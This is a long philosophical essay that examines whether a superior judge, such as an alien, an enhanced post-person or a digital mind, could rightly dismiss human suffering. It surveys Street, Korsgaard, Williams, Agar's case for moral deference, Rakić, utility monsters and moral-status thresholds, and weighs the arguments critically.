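Chappell objects that Indy no longer cares about the calendar. If his captors locked him in a dungeon without a clock, he might notice one day that he had stopped minding pain, and infer that it was Tuesday. To isolate the attitude Parfit had in mind, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the suffering. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does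 care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he looks as irrational as before.

This is a good objection to using Indy to make Street's view appealing, since the description makes him sympathetic by removing most of his suffering. But Street can accept that someone who chose the Tuesday agony would horrify us. In her view, the choice would be a mistake only if it conflicted with the person's other values, and Chappell's machine doesn't show that it must. The superior judge is also easier to make sense of than Indy because the judge, unlike Indy, will never feel the pain it ignores.

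Street also uses her eccentric characters to argue against realism. If realism is true, the coherent Caligula has missed the truth about what matters, and so has another character, who cares about counting blades of grass, though both are as sure of themselves as we are. She concludes that if such a truth exists, we have probably missed it too, like people who have bought one ticket in an enormous lottery.

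*Moral Lottery* (Chappell, 2011) replies that we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works, and that we have no comparable reason to give every possible morality equal odds. This seems right. Someone who thinks torture for fun is obviously bad doesn't have to treat Caligula's values as equally likely to be correct. But the judge can use the same defence. It may find it just as obvious that human pain doesn't matter, and so start by treating its own view as more likely than ours.

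Street doesn't think that a species has standards beyond those of its members. As Guardo quotes her, the reasons humans share depend on similarities in their values and circumstances, and therefore on a common human nature that might have been different. A judge that valued our relief would have a reason to lift the press, whatever it was made of. She has also looked for a way to make other people's suffering feel closer to our own. In a talk that The Bates Student reported, she discussed Victoria, a hiker with a broken leg, and drew on Eastern meditative traditions that stress how thin the separation is between oneself and others. She presented this as an alternative to objective values. Whether a judge has a reason to help, by its own standards, may then depend on whether it comes to see itself in the person in the press.

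### Important to whom?

Christine Korsgaard, who says that values depend on relations between persons, makes a related argument in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), that nothing can be important without being important to someone. When people say that humans are more important than other animals, she asks to whom. We may be more important to ourselves, but a mouse's life is important to the mouse. There is no point of view outside all creatures from which we could compare the two and conclude that the human is more important.

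If she is right, it makes no sense for the judge to say that the crushed hand is unimportant from outside every point of view, because things can be important or unimportant only from within one. The judge would also be wrong to say that our pain matters to nobody, since it matters desperately to the person who feels it. The judge could truthfully say "It doesn't matter to me", but this only describes the judge's own attitude, which nobody in the factory had disputed.

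But Korsgaard is not a relativist, and Guardo contrasts her with Street on this point. In her earlier work, Korsgaard held that the truth of a judgement about reasons depends on a point of view, but that some moral judgements are true from every possible point of view. *Fellow Creatures* makes a similarly ambitious argument. When we pursue what is good for us, we treat it as good absolutely, as something that others have reason to respect. We do this simply because we are creatures for whom things can go well or badly, not because any fact about our place in the universe entitles us to. Other animals are such creatures too, so we should also treat what is good for them as good absolutely.

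This argument works against a judge that expects others to respect its interests but ignores ours. It may not work against every judge. A being could pursue its own good without thinking that anyone else had a reason to care, just as a chess player tries to win without thinking that the opponent should want this too. Street would say that such a being could be entirely coherent, while Korsgaard would say that something must be wrong with it as an agent. Until that dispute is settled, only the negative part of Korsgaard's argument is safe, namely that a judge with no point of view of its own would have no verdict to give.

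### Which side are you on?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams also denied that there is a cosmic point of view, but he drew a less impartial conclusion. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he defends the special concern that humans have for one another. The fact that a human being is trapped in a burning building is enough to move us to attempt a rescue. Critics call this concern speciesism, on the model of racism. Williams thinks it would be a mistake to believe that humans are more important to the universe, but that we don't need this belief to favor them, because they are more important to us and we are the ones deciding what to do.

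Williams tests this with visitors from space who are much nicer than Harman's. They are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, and better than we are at controlling their aggression. They have studied our history and concluded that our prejudices are incurable, so this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams asks what a person should do if the visitors thought this and their argument seemed sound, though he doesn't claim that wise visitors would think it. Someone who tried to judge everything impartially might have to help them. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left at this stage.

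Williams's question is more provocative in his own scenario than in some later uses. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), an article from Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, argues that a moral civilisation of superior visitors, the Gorgons, would not experiment on a moral species like ours. It raises Williams's question only in case the Gorgons turn out to be malevolent. But hardly anyone needs loyalty to their species as a reason to resist malevolent invaders. Williams made his visitors well-meaning so that the only possible objection to them would be whose side they were on.

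Peter Singer replied in 2009 that in wars and in racial and religious conflicts, people have asked "Which side are you on?" to make doubt look like treason. The question leads people to consider who is one of us instead of what is right. In his view, a courageous person should side with whoever is doing the right thing, even if that is not their own tribe or species.

Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher who writes about human enhancement, made a similar attack in the same year. According to Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Savulescu thinks that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and overlooks how arbitrary species membership is. Savulescu also objects that Williams relies on a disputed theory of reasons, on which a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. Grau defends Williams against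 these charges, as does Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*.

Williams expected the comparison with racism. He observed that racists have seldom thought "he's white" was enough of a reason by itself, and have added false claims about intelligence or character. "She's a human being" seems to need no such support. This fairly describes how most racists have argued, but it would not answer a racist who dropped the false claims and appealed to loyalty alone. To answer that person, we have to explain why loyalty to a species is respectable when loyalty to a race is not. Any explanation that appeals to what the excluded people can feel will be hard to confine to humans.

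The judge can also appeal to loyalty. If we have reason enough to run into a burning building because the victim is one of us, then the judge may have reason enough to leave the press alone because the victim is not one of its own. Williams gives humans a reason to stand by the person in the press, but he gives that person no argument to offer the judge. Singer does provide one, since he thinks the judge must count human interests equally with its own. But if the well-meaning visitors had weighed everyone's interests correctly, and the balance favoured removing us, Singer would have to take their side.

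### Jane Austen and the enhanced judge

The philosopher Nicholas Agar applies a similar idea to beings that might descend from us. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he argues that parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old get married or join the army, however persuasive the child is, because the adult the child becomes will be better informed and would probably regret it. Most children want to grow up, so the adult's view has authority over them. An adult who expected to become vastly more intelligent through enhancement would be in the same position as the child.

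Most adults do not expect this. Agar therefore thinks they can be justified in rejecting the authority of an enhanced judge who dismissed their deepest commitments, such as love for a spouse or a lifelong passion for Jane Austen's novels, as worthless. He thinks it would be a mistake for him to become such a judge, or a chimpanzee, given what he values now, though he doesn't consider either objectively inferior.

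This is persuasive about Jane Austen, but it's less clear that it covers agony. James Hughes notes in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007) that Agar himself distinguishes the two kinds of case. For Agar, valuing distinctively human things is a local choice that gives life meaning, while respect for another person's moral status is universal and compulsory. A judge that dismissed *Emma* would just have different tastes, but one that dismissed the person in the press would be denying something Agar thinks binds everybody. He has argued for deferring to beings wiser than ourselves on questions of that kind.

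In the same exchange, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses another of Agar's comparisons. Agar sees no more reason to adopt the values of beings with better intellects than to adopt those of dogs, which have a better sense of smell than we do. Bostrom agrees that we needn't accept something as valuable just because some possible posthuman would value it. He adds that we have even less reason to do so if values depend on the valuer, since the posthuman's values might not be ours.

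Bostrom points out that values can depend on us and still be beyond our grasp. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you, roughly, if you would desire to desire it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A superior judge might know better than you what you would desire in that condition. So even if all standards belong to particular minds, the judge could still correct us about what our own standards imply. It might be able to show a miser that he would not want to want money if he understood it fully. It would find it harder to correct the person in the press, who is already about as well acquainted with agony as anyone could be.

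### Visitors who cannot bear our pain

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), superior visitors reach the opposite verdict from the judge's. A human spaceship meets two alien species. One of them, the Babyeaters, eat most of their own children, who are conscious and die slowly. The Babyeaters consider this central to morality, much as Darwin's bees would regard killing their brothers, and they pity humans for not doing it. The human crew are appalled and discuss stopping them by force.

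The other species, the Super Happy People, are far more advanced than humans or the Babyeaters. They find suffering unbearable and can't understand why humans allow their children to feel pain. They propose to alter all three species. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the young become conscious, humans would lose the capacity for pain, and the Super Happy People would take on some of the others' values in return. In one ending humanity submits, and in the other the crew blow up a star to cut off the route to the human worlds, killing the people who haven't escaped.

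The humans in the story want to do to the Babyeaters what the Super Happy People want to do to humans. If standards belong to kinds of mind, the crew can say that they prefer human values to those of either alien species, but they can't say that the Babyeaters are wrong about children in any sense in which humans aren't also wrong about pain. A realist has a different difficulty, because if pain is bad no matter who is judging, that counts in favour of both interventions. A realist who wants to save the children and refuse the cure for pain therefore has to find something else that matters, such as people's freedom to run their own lives.

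The relativist can refuse the Super Happy People's cure without an argument. Their horror at our pain has no more authority over us than the superior judge's indifference to it, because both come from standards that we don't share. But relativism also gives us no grounds for telling either of them that they are mistaken. Harman compares moral disagreement with disagreement about motion. If Jill, on Saturn, says that a man sitting still on Earth is moving, she is right relative to Saturn, and he is right relative to Earth when he says that he isn't. He doesn't have to accept her claim, but he can't call it a mistake either.

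In the factory, the person could still scream at the judge, fight it and call it an enemy. The person could also appeal to the judge's own standards by asking whether it minds its own pain and what it would want from a being as far above it as it is above us. This might work on a judge that had never thought about the question. But a judge that had thought about it, and whose values were consistent, could listen to all of this and still have no reason to lift the press.

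## The view that we should defer to a wiser judge

People can argue with the superior judge or reject its standards, but they could also believe it, as patients believe a diagnosis they can't understand.

Agar argues for this sort of moral deference in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2013). He thinks we should trust an enhanced judge about moral status, though he would not let one persuade him to stop loving Jane Austen. He calls humans mere persons, meaning beings that meet the standard for personhood and no higher one, and asks whether technology could turn some of us into post-persons, who would have a higher moral status.

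### Why we couldn't describe a higher status

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that there could be post-persons, partly because nobody can say what would make them count for more. A being that could read and remember all twenty volumes of the Oxford English Dictionary in a few minutes seems to be just a cleverer person. Buchanan admits that our failure to imagine a higher status doesn't make it impossible, but he finds the idea unconvincing until someone describes what would give a being that status.

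Agar calls this the inexpressibility problem. He replies that if higher statuses existed, we should expect to be unable to describe them:

- On many accounts, what makes a being a person is a cognitive capacity, such as the ability to reason about what to do and to hold others to account.
- A higher status would rest on a more advanced capacity of the same sort.
- Anyone who really understood this more advanced reasoning could do it, even if only slowly and with mistakes.
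- Anyone who could do it at all would already have the higher status.
- So mere persons can't properly understand what would give a being that status.

Agar compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of proof in arithmetic. Many people can say that it shows arithmetic to be incomplete, but someone who really understands the proof could write out the main steps. In *Still afraid of needy post-persons*, his reply to critics, Agar (2013) argues similarly that a mouse that truly understood why persons have a higher status than mice would be reasoning as persons do, and so would be a person. In an earlier exchange, the philosopher David DeGrazia had tried to describe how enhancement might raise moral status. Agar (2012) replied in *Why we can't really say what post-persons are* that such descriptions fail because of their audience.

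Understanding a capacity probably doesn't always require having it. Someone without perfect pitch can know what it is and why choirs value it. Agar can answer that reasoning is different, because seeing why a kind of reasoning matters may involve following it. But even if he is right, we would be just as unable to describe higher statuses if there weren't any. He accepts this, so he looks for another way to find out whether they exist.

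### Surprising mathematics

Agar suggests relying on someone who lacks our limitations. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999..., with the nines repeating forever, equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians say so. He thinks we should defer to a superior being's views about moral status in the same way, as long as the being is sincere.

To support this, Agar appeals to the philosopher Michael Smith's view that the true moral claims are those people would agree to if they were ideally rational and informed. Nobody will ever be in that position, and Agar concedes that even enhanced beings would make mistakes and not know some facts. But he expects them to know every morally relevant fact that we know, and some we don't, and to reason about them better. Their conclusions are therefore more likely than ours to match those of ideal judges. If the superior judge sincerely says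 that the crushed hand doesn't matter, its opinion should outweigh ours.

Unlike Nagel's realism, Smith's account implies that a claim can't be true if all ideal judges would reject it. But the superior judge isn't ideal, so even on Smith's account its verdict can't make our pain unimportant. The verdict is only evidence of what ideal judges would agree on, and it comes from a single judge. If we also met Yudkowsky's Super Happy People, who find our pain unbearable, we would have to decide whether they or the judge were closer to the ideal, although we couldn't follow the reasoning of either.

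Agar assumes that superior beings know every morally relevant fact that we know. This is plausible for post-persons who used to be human and can remember breaking a leg, but less plausible for a visitor that has never been hurt. Such a visitor may not know what having a crushed hand is like, despite its knowledge of physical facts.

### Can we trust a moral expert we can't check?

In *Devoured by our own children*, one of several commentaries on Agar's paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Wasserman (2013) points out that if Agar is right, post-persons might be entitled to sacrifice us, and we wouldn't even have the consolation of being able to complain. He questions whether experts can reason their way to moral truths as they do to mathematical ones, a belief he considers extreme even for a moral realist. He says Smith himself points only to the gradual agreement people have reached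 on slavery, democracy and the rights of workers and women.

That history is some evidence that moral inquiry can make progress, but much weaker evidence that one brilliant mind could find the answer first and report it to everyone else. Mathematicians can do this, but they also publish their proofs, and other people check them. Agar's example has a proof that a schoolchild can follow. If *x* = 0.999..., then 10*x* = 9.999.... Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 9*x* = 9, so *x* = 1. Agar may still find the result absurd, but he can check the proof himself.

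Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, makes a similar objection. Students who rely on a teacher could in principle come to understand what the teacher is telling them, but according to Agar, we could never understand a post-person's reasons for claiming a higher status. Neiders also doubts that we could recognise the beings we are supposed to defer to. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains that Sarah McGrath has raised this problem for human moral experts. Experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent and uncontroversial way to check who gets things right, and McGrath thinks that we have no such check in ethics. We can test an astronomer by waiting for the eclipse. We can also test the superior judge's predictions of when the person in the press will scream, but that tests its knowledge of human bodies and doesn't show whether this kind of intelligence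 makes anyone a better judge of what matters.

The inexpressibility problem makes this worse for Agar. He says we need to defer because we can't understand the judge's reasons, but if we can't understand them, we also can't tell a wise judge from one that is only clever or one that is lying. In his reply, Agar says that mere persons can predict the judgements that beings without our limitations would make, and infer from these that higher statuses exist. But the better we are at predicting those judgements, the less we need to defer, and if we are bad at it, we can't rely much on our predictions.

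Wasserman also doubts that post-persons would decide in good faith that they had higher status. A being that stands to gain from a verdict has a motive to reach it, and superior intelligence would help it find impressive arguments. Agar's condition that the judge be sincere doesn't remove this worry, since people who talk themselves into a convenient belief usually believe it sincerely.

Hauskeller (2013), in *The moral status of post-persons*, thinks that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for a difference in capacities that strikes us as morally relevant. A rock has no moral status because it can't feel or think. On this view, a judge who says we lack the status that would make our pain matter has to name the capacity we lack, and we have to be able to see why that capacity is relevant. A mouse can be hurt whatever its moral status, even if, as Agar would say, it couldn't see the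 relevance of our capacities.

### Deferring about our own destruction

Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons, because they would probably be justified in sacrificing us for their own benefit. Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, accepts that there could be beings of higher status but accuses Agar of bias. Persson argues that the arrival of post-persons might be bad for mere persons without being bad overall, since the benefits to post-persons might outweigh the harm to us. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, asks us to imagine a godlike observer of a world that contains animals but no persons. Adding persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it isn't at all clear that the observer would be wrong to add them.

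Both philosophers ask Agar to be more impartial, but they don't ask him to give up his own judgement, as Rakić (2015) does in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*. Rakić believes that post-persons would probably spare us, partly because they would owe their existence to us. But he argues that if they did decide to annihilate humanity, their decision would necessarily be morally better than our wish to survive. He reasons that post-persons are by his definition morally enhanced, and that morally enhanced beings make better moral judgements than we do. Anyone who cares about morality should therefore accept post-persons' judgements and act on them.

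This doesn't follow. Rakić mainly understands moral enhancement as closing the gap between what a being thinks it ought to do and what it actually does. A fanatic who always does what he thinks he ought to do has closed this gap, and his false beliefs are more dangerous as a result. Even if post-persons also had better moral beliefs than ours on the whole, they could be wrong on a particular question, just as a chess grandmaster occasionally makes a blunder a beginner would have avoided. To know whether we should accept their decision to annihilate us, we would need to know how likely they were to be wrong about that decision.

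### A higher rank for them or no rank for us

Agar infers that there are probably moral statuses above that of persons, since rocks, sentient animals and persons already have different statuses. He also says that sentient animals count in their own right, though less than persons do. Someone who rescued a rock from a burning building and left a cat to burn would be making a moral mistake. So our pain would still matter even if the judge ranked as far above us as we rank above the cat.

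*The perils of post-persons* (Sparrow, 2012) describes how our status might fall further. What we count as reasoning, or as a justification that one person can give to another, depends on how creatures like us live. Beings that lived for 100,000 years might think we can't sustain a thought long enough to reason properly. Beings that communicated directly from brain to brain might struggle to see us as making coherent moral claims. We deny that children are persons although they can reason to some extent, and these beings might similarly decide that none of us had ever been persons, though even this would only put us in the same category as the cat.

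To put us in the same category as the rock, the judge has to say that we don't feel anything or that feeling isn't enough to matter morally. The inexpressibility problem doesn't support either claim, because it concerns statuses that depend on a cognitive capacity we lack, whereas the cat ranks above the rock because it is sentient, and so are we. If the judge insists that nothing matters morally unless it has some capacity we can't understand, then the cat doesn't matter either, and Agar loses one of the three examples from which he infers that there are higher statuses.

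Agar's case for deference is easier to extend. If we should trust a sincere and better-informed judge about who ranks above us, perhaps we should also trust it about whether we have any rank at all. However, most of us have little to set against the judge's opinion on the first question, because we have no firm opinion about the status of beings we have never met. On the second, we already believe that agony matters, and few moral beliefs are as secure.

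### Believing without understanding

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring about morality, even to a reliable human expert. The best-known is Alison Hills, who argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that normal adults usually have strong reasons not to defer, though there are probably situations in which people should. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* explains that Hills distinguishes moral knowledge from moral understanding, which consists of being able to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Someone who defers may end up with a true belief but none of these abilities.

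Someone who took Agar's word that 0.999... equals 1 might not know that 0.4999... equals 0.5. Similarly, if we accepted on trust that the crushed hand didn't matter, we wouldn't know whether a toothache mattered, or whether we should still give painkillers to a dog. We would have to ask the judge about each new case, and we could only tell the person whose hand was crushed that somebody cleverer had said it didn't matter.

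Hills and McGrath also think deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this concern to Kant's view that we should do what duty requires because duty requires it. Someone who does the right thing only because they were told to does not seem to meet this standard.

These are real drawbacks, but they don't show that we should ignore the judge. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives us knowledge at best, and that understanding is valuable in ways that mere knowledge is not, but argues that we don't gain understanding by disregarding testimony we know to be reliable. Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* similarly argues that it might have been better to learn a moral fact without deferring, but that when doing so would have serious drawbacks, a person who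 refuses to defer may well do something wrong.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills overlooks the importance of first-hand experience. Someone in agony may be unable to explain anything but still understand something about agony that a fluent observer doesn't. If so, the superior judge might lack moral understanding.

David Enoch defends deference in *A defense of moral deference* (2014). In his own summary, *Moral Deference*, he starts from the claim that, other things being equal, we are morally obliged to minimise the risk of doing wrong. If someone else is less likely to be mistaken than we are, following their judgement can minimise that risk. Enoch concludes that deferring is sometimes admirable and even required.

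He agrees that moral deference seems fishy, and explains this by its connection with our emotions. We want people to care about the particular things that are good or bad, not only about doing whatever happens to be right. A good passer-by is upset by the crushed hand itself. A passer-by who checked with the judge before feeling anything would be missing something, even if the judge was always right.

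### When an expert's claim seems absurd

If we defer, we could treat the judge's verdict as strong evidence and weigh it against our own reasons, or let it replace them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks it should replace them, and she bases this on Joseph Raz's view of legitimate orders, which she extends to belief.

Lackey describes an experiment that Zagzebski uses to support her view. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and subjects try to predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green only about 75% of the time, which makes them right just 62.5% of the time if the flashes follow no pattern. People who sometimes overrule an expert on a hunch may do worse in the same way. But the rats do well because they have seen how often the light flashes green, and we have no such record of the superior judge's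 verdicts on whether agony matters.

Lackey thinks that we should treat what experts say as advice, not as a replacement for our own reasons. She imagines that her pastor, whom she has good reason to consider an authority on morality, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaced all her other evidence, it would be rational for her to believe him. She thinks that is plainly wrong, and that she should be able to reject his claim because she has so much evidence against it. On this view, an absurd enough conclusion is evidence that the expert is mistaken.

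Grundmann disagrees in *Preemptive Authority*. A claim can seem obviously false to us only because we don't know enough. For example, if a rope tied tightly round the equator were made 12 metres longer, most people would expect it to lie almost flat on the ground, but it would stand about 1.9 metres above the surface all the way round. Grundmann says that if an expert has already considered all our reasons and still disagrees with us, we count those reasons twice when we set them against the expert's conclusion.

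However, Grundmann thinks this applies only when we have no reason to believe that we have evidence the expert lacks. If you feel terrible pain and a doctor looks at your brain scans and says you aren't in pain, you can reject what the doctor says, because you have access to your pain that the doctor lacks. For the same reason, the person in the press can reject a verdict that humans feel nothing. It is less clear that they can reject a verdict that their pain is real but unimportant. But if Nagel is right that the experience of pain is itself evidence that pain is bad, then a judge that has never felt pain lacks some of the evidence, and Grundmann's argument for letting its word replace our reasons doesn't apply.

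### How often would the judge be wrong?

Both sides have a point about absurd claims, since experts say strange things that turn out to be true and also make strange mistakes. What we should believe after hearing the verdict depends on how common each is.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose we start out 99% sure that our agony matters, and that if it didn't matter, the judge would say so 90% of the time. Across 100,000 moral questions about which we are this sure, we would be right about 99,000 and wrong about 1,000, and the judge would correctly contradict us on 900 of the 1,000.

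If the judge also contradicts us 30% of the time when we are right, it does so on 29,700 questions. It then contradicts us 30,600 times in total, and we are right in about 97% of those cases. So after hearing the verdict, we should still be about 97% sure that our agony matters. If the judge instead contradicts us only 0.1% of the time when we are right, it does so on 99 questions. We are then right in only about 10% of the 999 cases where it contradicts us, so we should conclude that our agony probably doesn't matter.

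In both cases the judge is equally good at noticing when we are wrong, and the only difference is how often it contradicts us when we are right. Its verdict brings us below 50% only if it makes this mistake less than about once in every 110 times we are right. If we started out 99.9% sure, the threshold would be about once in 1,100. So someone who is extremely confident that agony matters can reject the verdict of a very good judge without being stubborn, provided that their initial confidence was reasonable.

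The relevant error rate is the judge's rate on this question, which may be much higher than its average. A judge could be right about nearly everything in ethics and still misjudge the suffering of weaker creatures, as powerful people often do.

Wasserman's doubt about the judge's good faith also makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the judge that makes the mistake only 0.1% of the time is acting in bad faith, and would dismiss our agony whatever the truth. After hearing the verdict, we should be about 85% sure that our agony matters, instead of 10%.

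Agreement among several judges could change our minds. If five judges each made the mistake 30% of the time, and all independently reached the same verdict, our confidence would fall from 99% to about 29%. This fits Smith's idea that moral truth is what ideal judges would agree on. But five judges who had learned their ethics from the same teacher, or who all owned shares in the factory, might tell us little more than one judge would.

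Even if we came to believe the verdict, we might still have to act as if it were false. Suppose we think there is only a 10% chance that the agony matters. We would lose little by treating the hand if the agony doesn't matter, but leaving it untreated would be a terrible wrong if it does. Under Enoch's duty to minimise the risk of wrongdoing, we should then treat the hand. The choice would be harder if there were only one dose of painkiller and the judge, whose own pain we were sure mattered, needed it too.

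## The view that our pain counts, but for less

The judge that took the only dose of painkiller could agree with everything the person in the press said and still hold that its own pain came first. Most people think about animals this way. They would be horrified to see someone torture a cow for fun, but would not give the cow a painkiller that a child needed.

We have to ask why the judge's own pain should come first, and how far that priority goes. Even if the judge is allowed to take the last painkiller, it may still have no right to crush our hands for its own benefit.

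### Utility monsters

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", a creature that gains enormously more from any sacrifice people make than they lose by it. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much well-being as possible, because the theory seems to require sacrificing all of us to the monster.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that conscious computer programs could resemble utility monsters in several ways. A program that ran a thousand times faster than a brain might have a thousand years of experiences in one calendar year. Programs might also need less energy than humans. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.

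Shulman and Bostrom think "utility monster" is an insulting name, so they use two others. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources, while a super-patient has a superhuman moral status. They cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks that the same amount of suffering matters more in a being of higher status, and that a being's status depends on its psychological capacities.

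Suppose we could measure pain, and the crushed hand scored 10. A judge with the same status as ours would have the better claim to the only dose if its own pain scored more than 10. A super-patient whose pain counted five times as much would have the better claim even with a headache that scored 3, because 3 × 5 is 15. But if the same dose could help two people with crushed hands, they should get it, because their pain would add up to 20. If pains add up in this way, enough human pain will outweigh a judge's, however large its multiplier is.

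Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if we reject utilitarianism and nobody may sacrifice us, beings that benefit more from scarce resources could have a stronger claim to them. They also suggest that evolution made our pains more intense than our pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal affects them as much. If so, a superior mind might find it easier to surpass us in bliss than in agony, though they think misery beyond human experience may be possible too.

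### More of the same, something new, or too many to count

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might matter more than we do. One is by having much more of whatever already makes humans matter, such as pleasure and pain, rationality, or the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play. But we don't rank humans this way. For example, we don't think moody people deserve more consideration than calm people, even though they feel more joy and misery.

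Schwitzgebel finds it plausible that everyone with enough of the relevant capacity has equal moral status, which would make superhumans our equals. To have higher status, they might need so much more of that capacity that they differed from us in kind. Alternatively, they could have the same formal status but still get priority in practice because they had more at stake, as utilitarians usually put humans before mice.

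A being might instead have higher standing than ours because it has some property that we can't conceive of, which Schwitzgebel calls Z. Humans may lack Z just as sea turtles, which can feel pleasure and pain, lack the ability to think about ethics. If only one thing gives a being moral standing, we can rule this out. But if several things do, we have no clear reason to think that humans have all of them. Unlike Agar's argument, this one doesn't require us to take a superior being's word for anything. But a being without Z can still be in pain, just as a being without Agar's higher statuses can.

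The remaining possibility Schwitzgebel raises is that we wouldn't know how many beings to count. He imagines a "fission-fusion monster", an artificial person that can split into a hundred copies and later merge them again. He thinks there may be no definite answer to whether it deserves the consideration due to one person or a hundred. If the judge could do this, it might split into a hundred judges with crushed limbs just before a doctor handed out the painkillers. It would seem unfair to reward it for that, but if every copy really suffered, the doctor would face a hundred times as much pain.

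### Is there a rank above persons?

Allen Buchanan sets out his doubts about post-persons in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He assumes that all beings with the characteristics sufficient for being a person have the same moral status, which he calls the moral equality assumption. He prefers a view derived from Kant, on which the important characteristic is the capacity to give and respond to reasons. Some people are better at this than others, but on Buchanan's view moral status depends only on having the capacity.

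This makes personhood a strong threshold, a level of capacity above which no further improvement raises moral status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements leave status unchanged, but very large ones may raise it. Thomas Douglas drew this distinction, and Agar illustrates it with a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class differ a good deal in ability, and learning a few new words won't move any of them up, but a large enough improvement will.

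Human persons can be equal under either kind of threshold. If we are all in the intermediate class, we have the same status whether or not the school also has an advanced class. So Buchanan can't show that the judge is merely our equal by pointing out that clever people don't outrank other people. Agar accepts that the idea of a weak threshold doesn't show that a higher status exists, either.

This is why Agar relies on his induction from rocks, sheep and persons to a fourth status. He argues that there is plenty of room for one, because he thinks practical reasoning is like mathematics, which nobody could finish learning, rather than English, which someone could in principle know perfectly by knowing everything that its speakers know between them. He therefore thinks that at least one of the possible improvements beyond the human range would probably bring a higher status. He compares his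 argument with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where researchers generalise from a single inhabited planet, whereas he has three statuses.

Three statuses is still a small number, and not everyone will agree with Agar that there are three. Peter Singer, for one, could say that we have observed only two, one for things with interests and one for things without.

DeGrazia argues that anyone who ranks persons above animals should accept that post-persons could rank above us. He imagines genetically enhanced people in 2145 who typically learn ten or twelve languages, easily notice what is influencing their thinking, and make moral judgements as reliably under stress as at leisure. We might seem to them such haphazard moral agents that we are hardly accountable for what we do.

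Buchanan could answer that beings who are only slightly accountable are still accountable. But DeGrazia says that a well-trained dog is slightly accountable too, since we can expect it to come when called and not to bite friends of the family. If we outrank dogs because we are so much more accountable than they are, post-persons could outrank us for the same reason.

Buchanan replies that dogs are not even slightly accountable for reasons. He thinks that being able to respond to reasons makes a large difference to how others should treat you, because they must reason with you instead of manipulating you. He can't see how being much better at it could matter as much, so he concludes that DeGrazia's post-persons would be more admirable than us but wouldn't have a higher status. He also asks DeGrazia where the next threshold is. If there isn't one and every improvement counts, there will be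 indefinitely many statuses, and some people will outrank others.

This is a fair question, but strong thresholds have a similar problem. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray 2020) describes an objection by Stan Husi. If status depends on something that comes in degrees, such as rationality, a being just above a strong threshold would lose a great deal of status by becoming slightly less rational, but would gain none by becoming vastly more rational. Husi thinks this asymmetry needs a compelling reason, and he doesn't find one. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* lists Korsgaard, Kagan and Buchanan himself among those who have discussed a related complaint, that it is arbitrary to treat beings very differently when they differ only slightly.

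McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects that Buchanan is right about improvements in capacities we already have. But he thinks enough improvements together might produce new capacities, as they did when our ancestors became self-conscious. For example, a superior being might directly experience other individuals' mental states while reflecting on them from its own point of view. McMahan thinks it is "too congenial to be true" that there is only one important threshold and that we happen to be above it. But a superior judge with this capacity would feel the crushed hand as the person does, and would find it harder than anyone to think that the pain was unimportant.

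Ranking by mental capacity would apply to humans too. McMahan says most people believe that surgeons may kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save an adult human, but must never do this to a human whose mental capacities are no higher than the chimpanzee's. He thinks nobody has explained how to reconcile these beliefs. If people with the most severe cognitive disabilities are our equals, then a big difference in capacity doesn't always mean a difference in status, and the judge can't assume that it outranks us. If capacity does determine status, those people rank with chimpanzees, which few of us are willing to say.

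DeGrazia tentatively prefers a view without ranks, in which all sentient beings have the same moral status and we owe more to some only because they have more at stake. Under this view, the judge could not claim the last painkiller for a headache. But Douglas points out that superior beings would probably have more and stronger interests than we do, so we might still owe them much more than they owed us.

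### Killing, using and hurting

Most of these authors are more concerned with whether superior beings would be justified in killing or using us than with whether our pain is less bad than theirs. McMahan's main subject is inviolability. People are inviolable if nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others, even when the others would gain more than the people sacrificed would lose. McMahan thinks most of us don't believe anyone is completely inviolable, because we would allow the killing of one innocent person if it were the only way to prevent the murder of a very large number of others. He concludes that violability comes in degrees.

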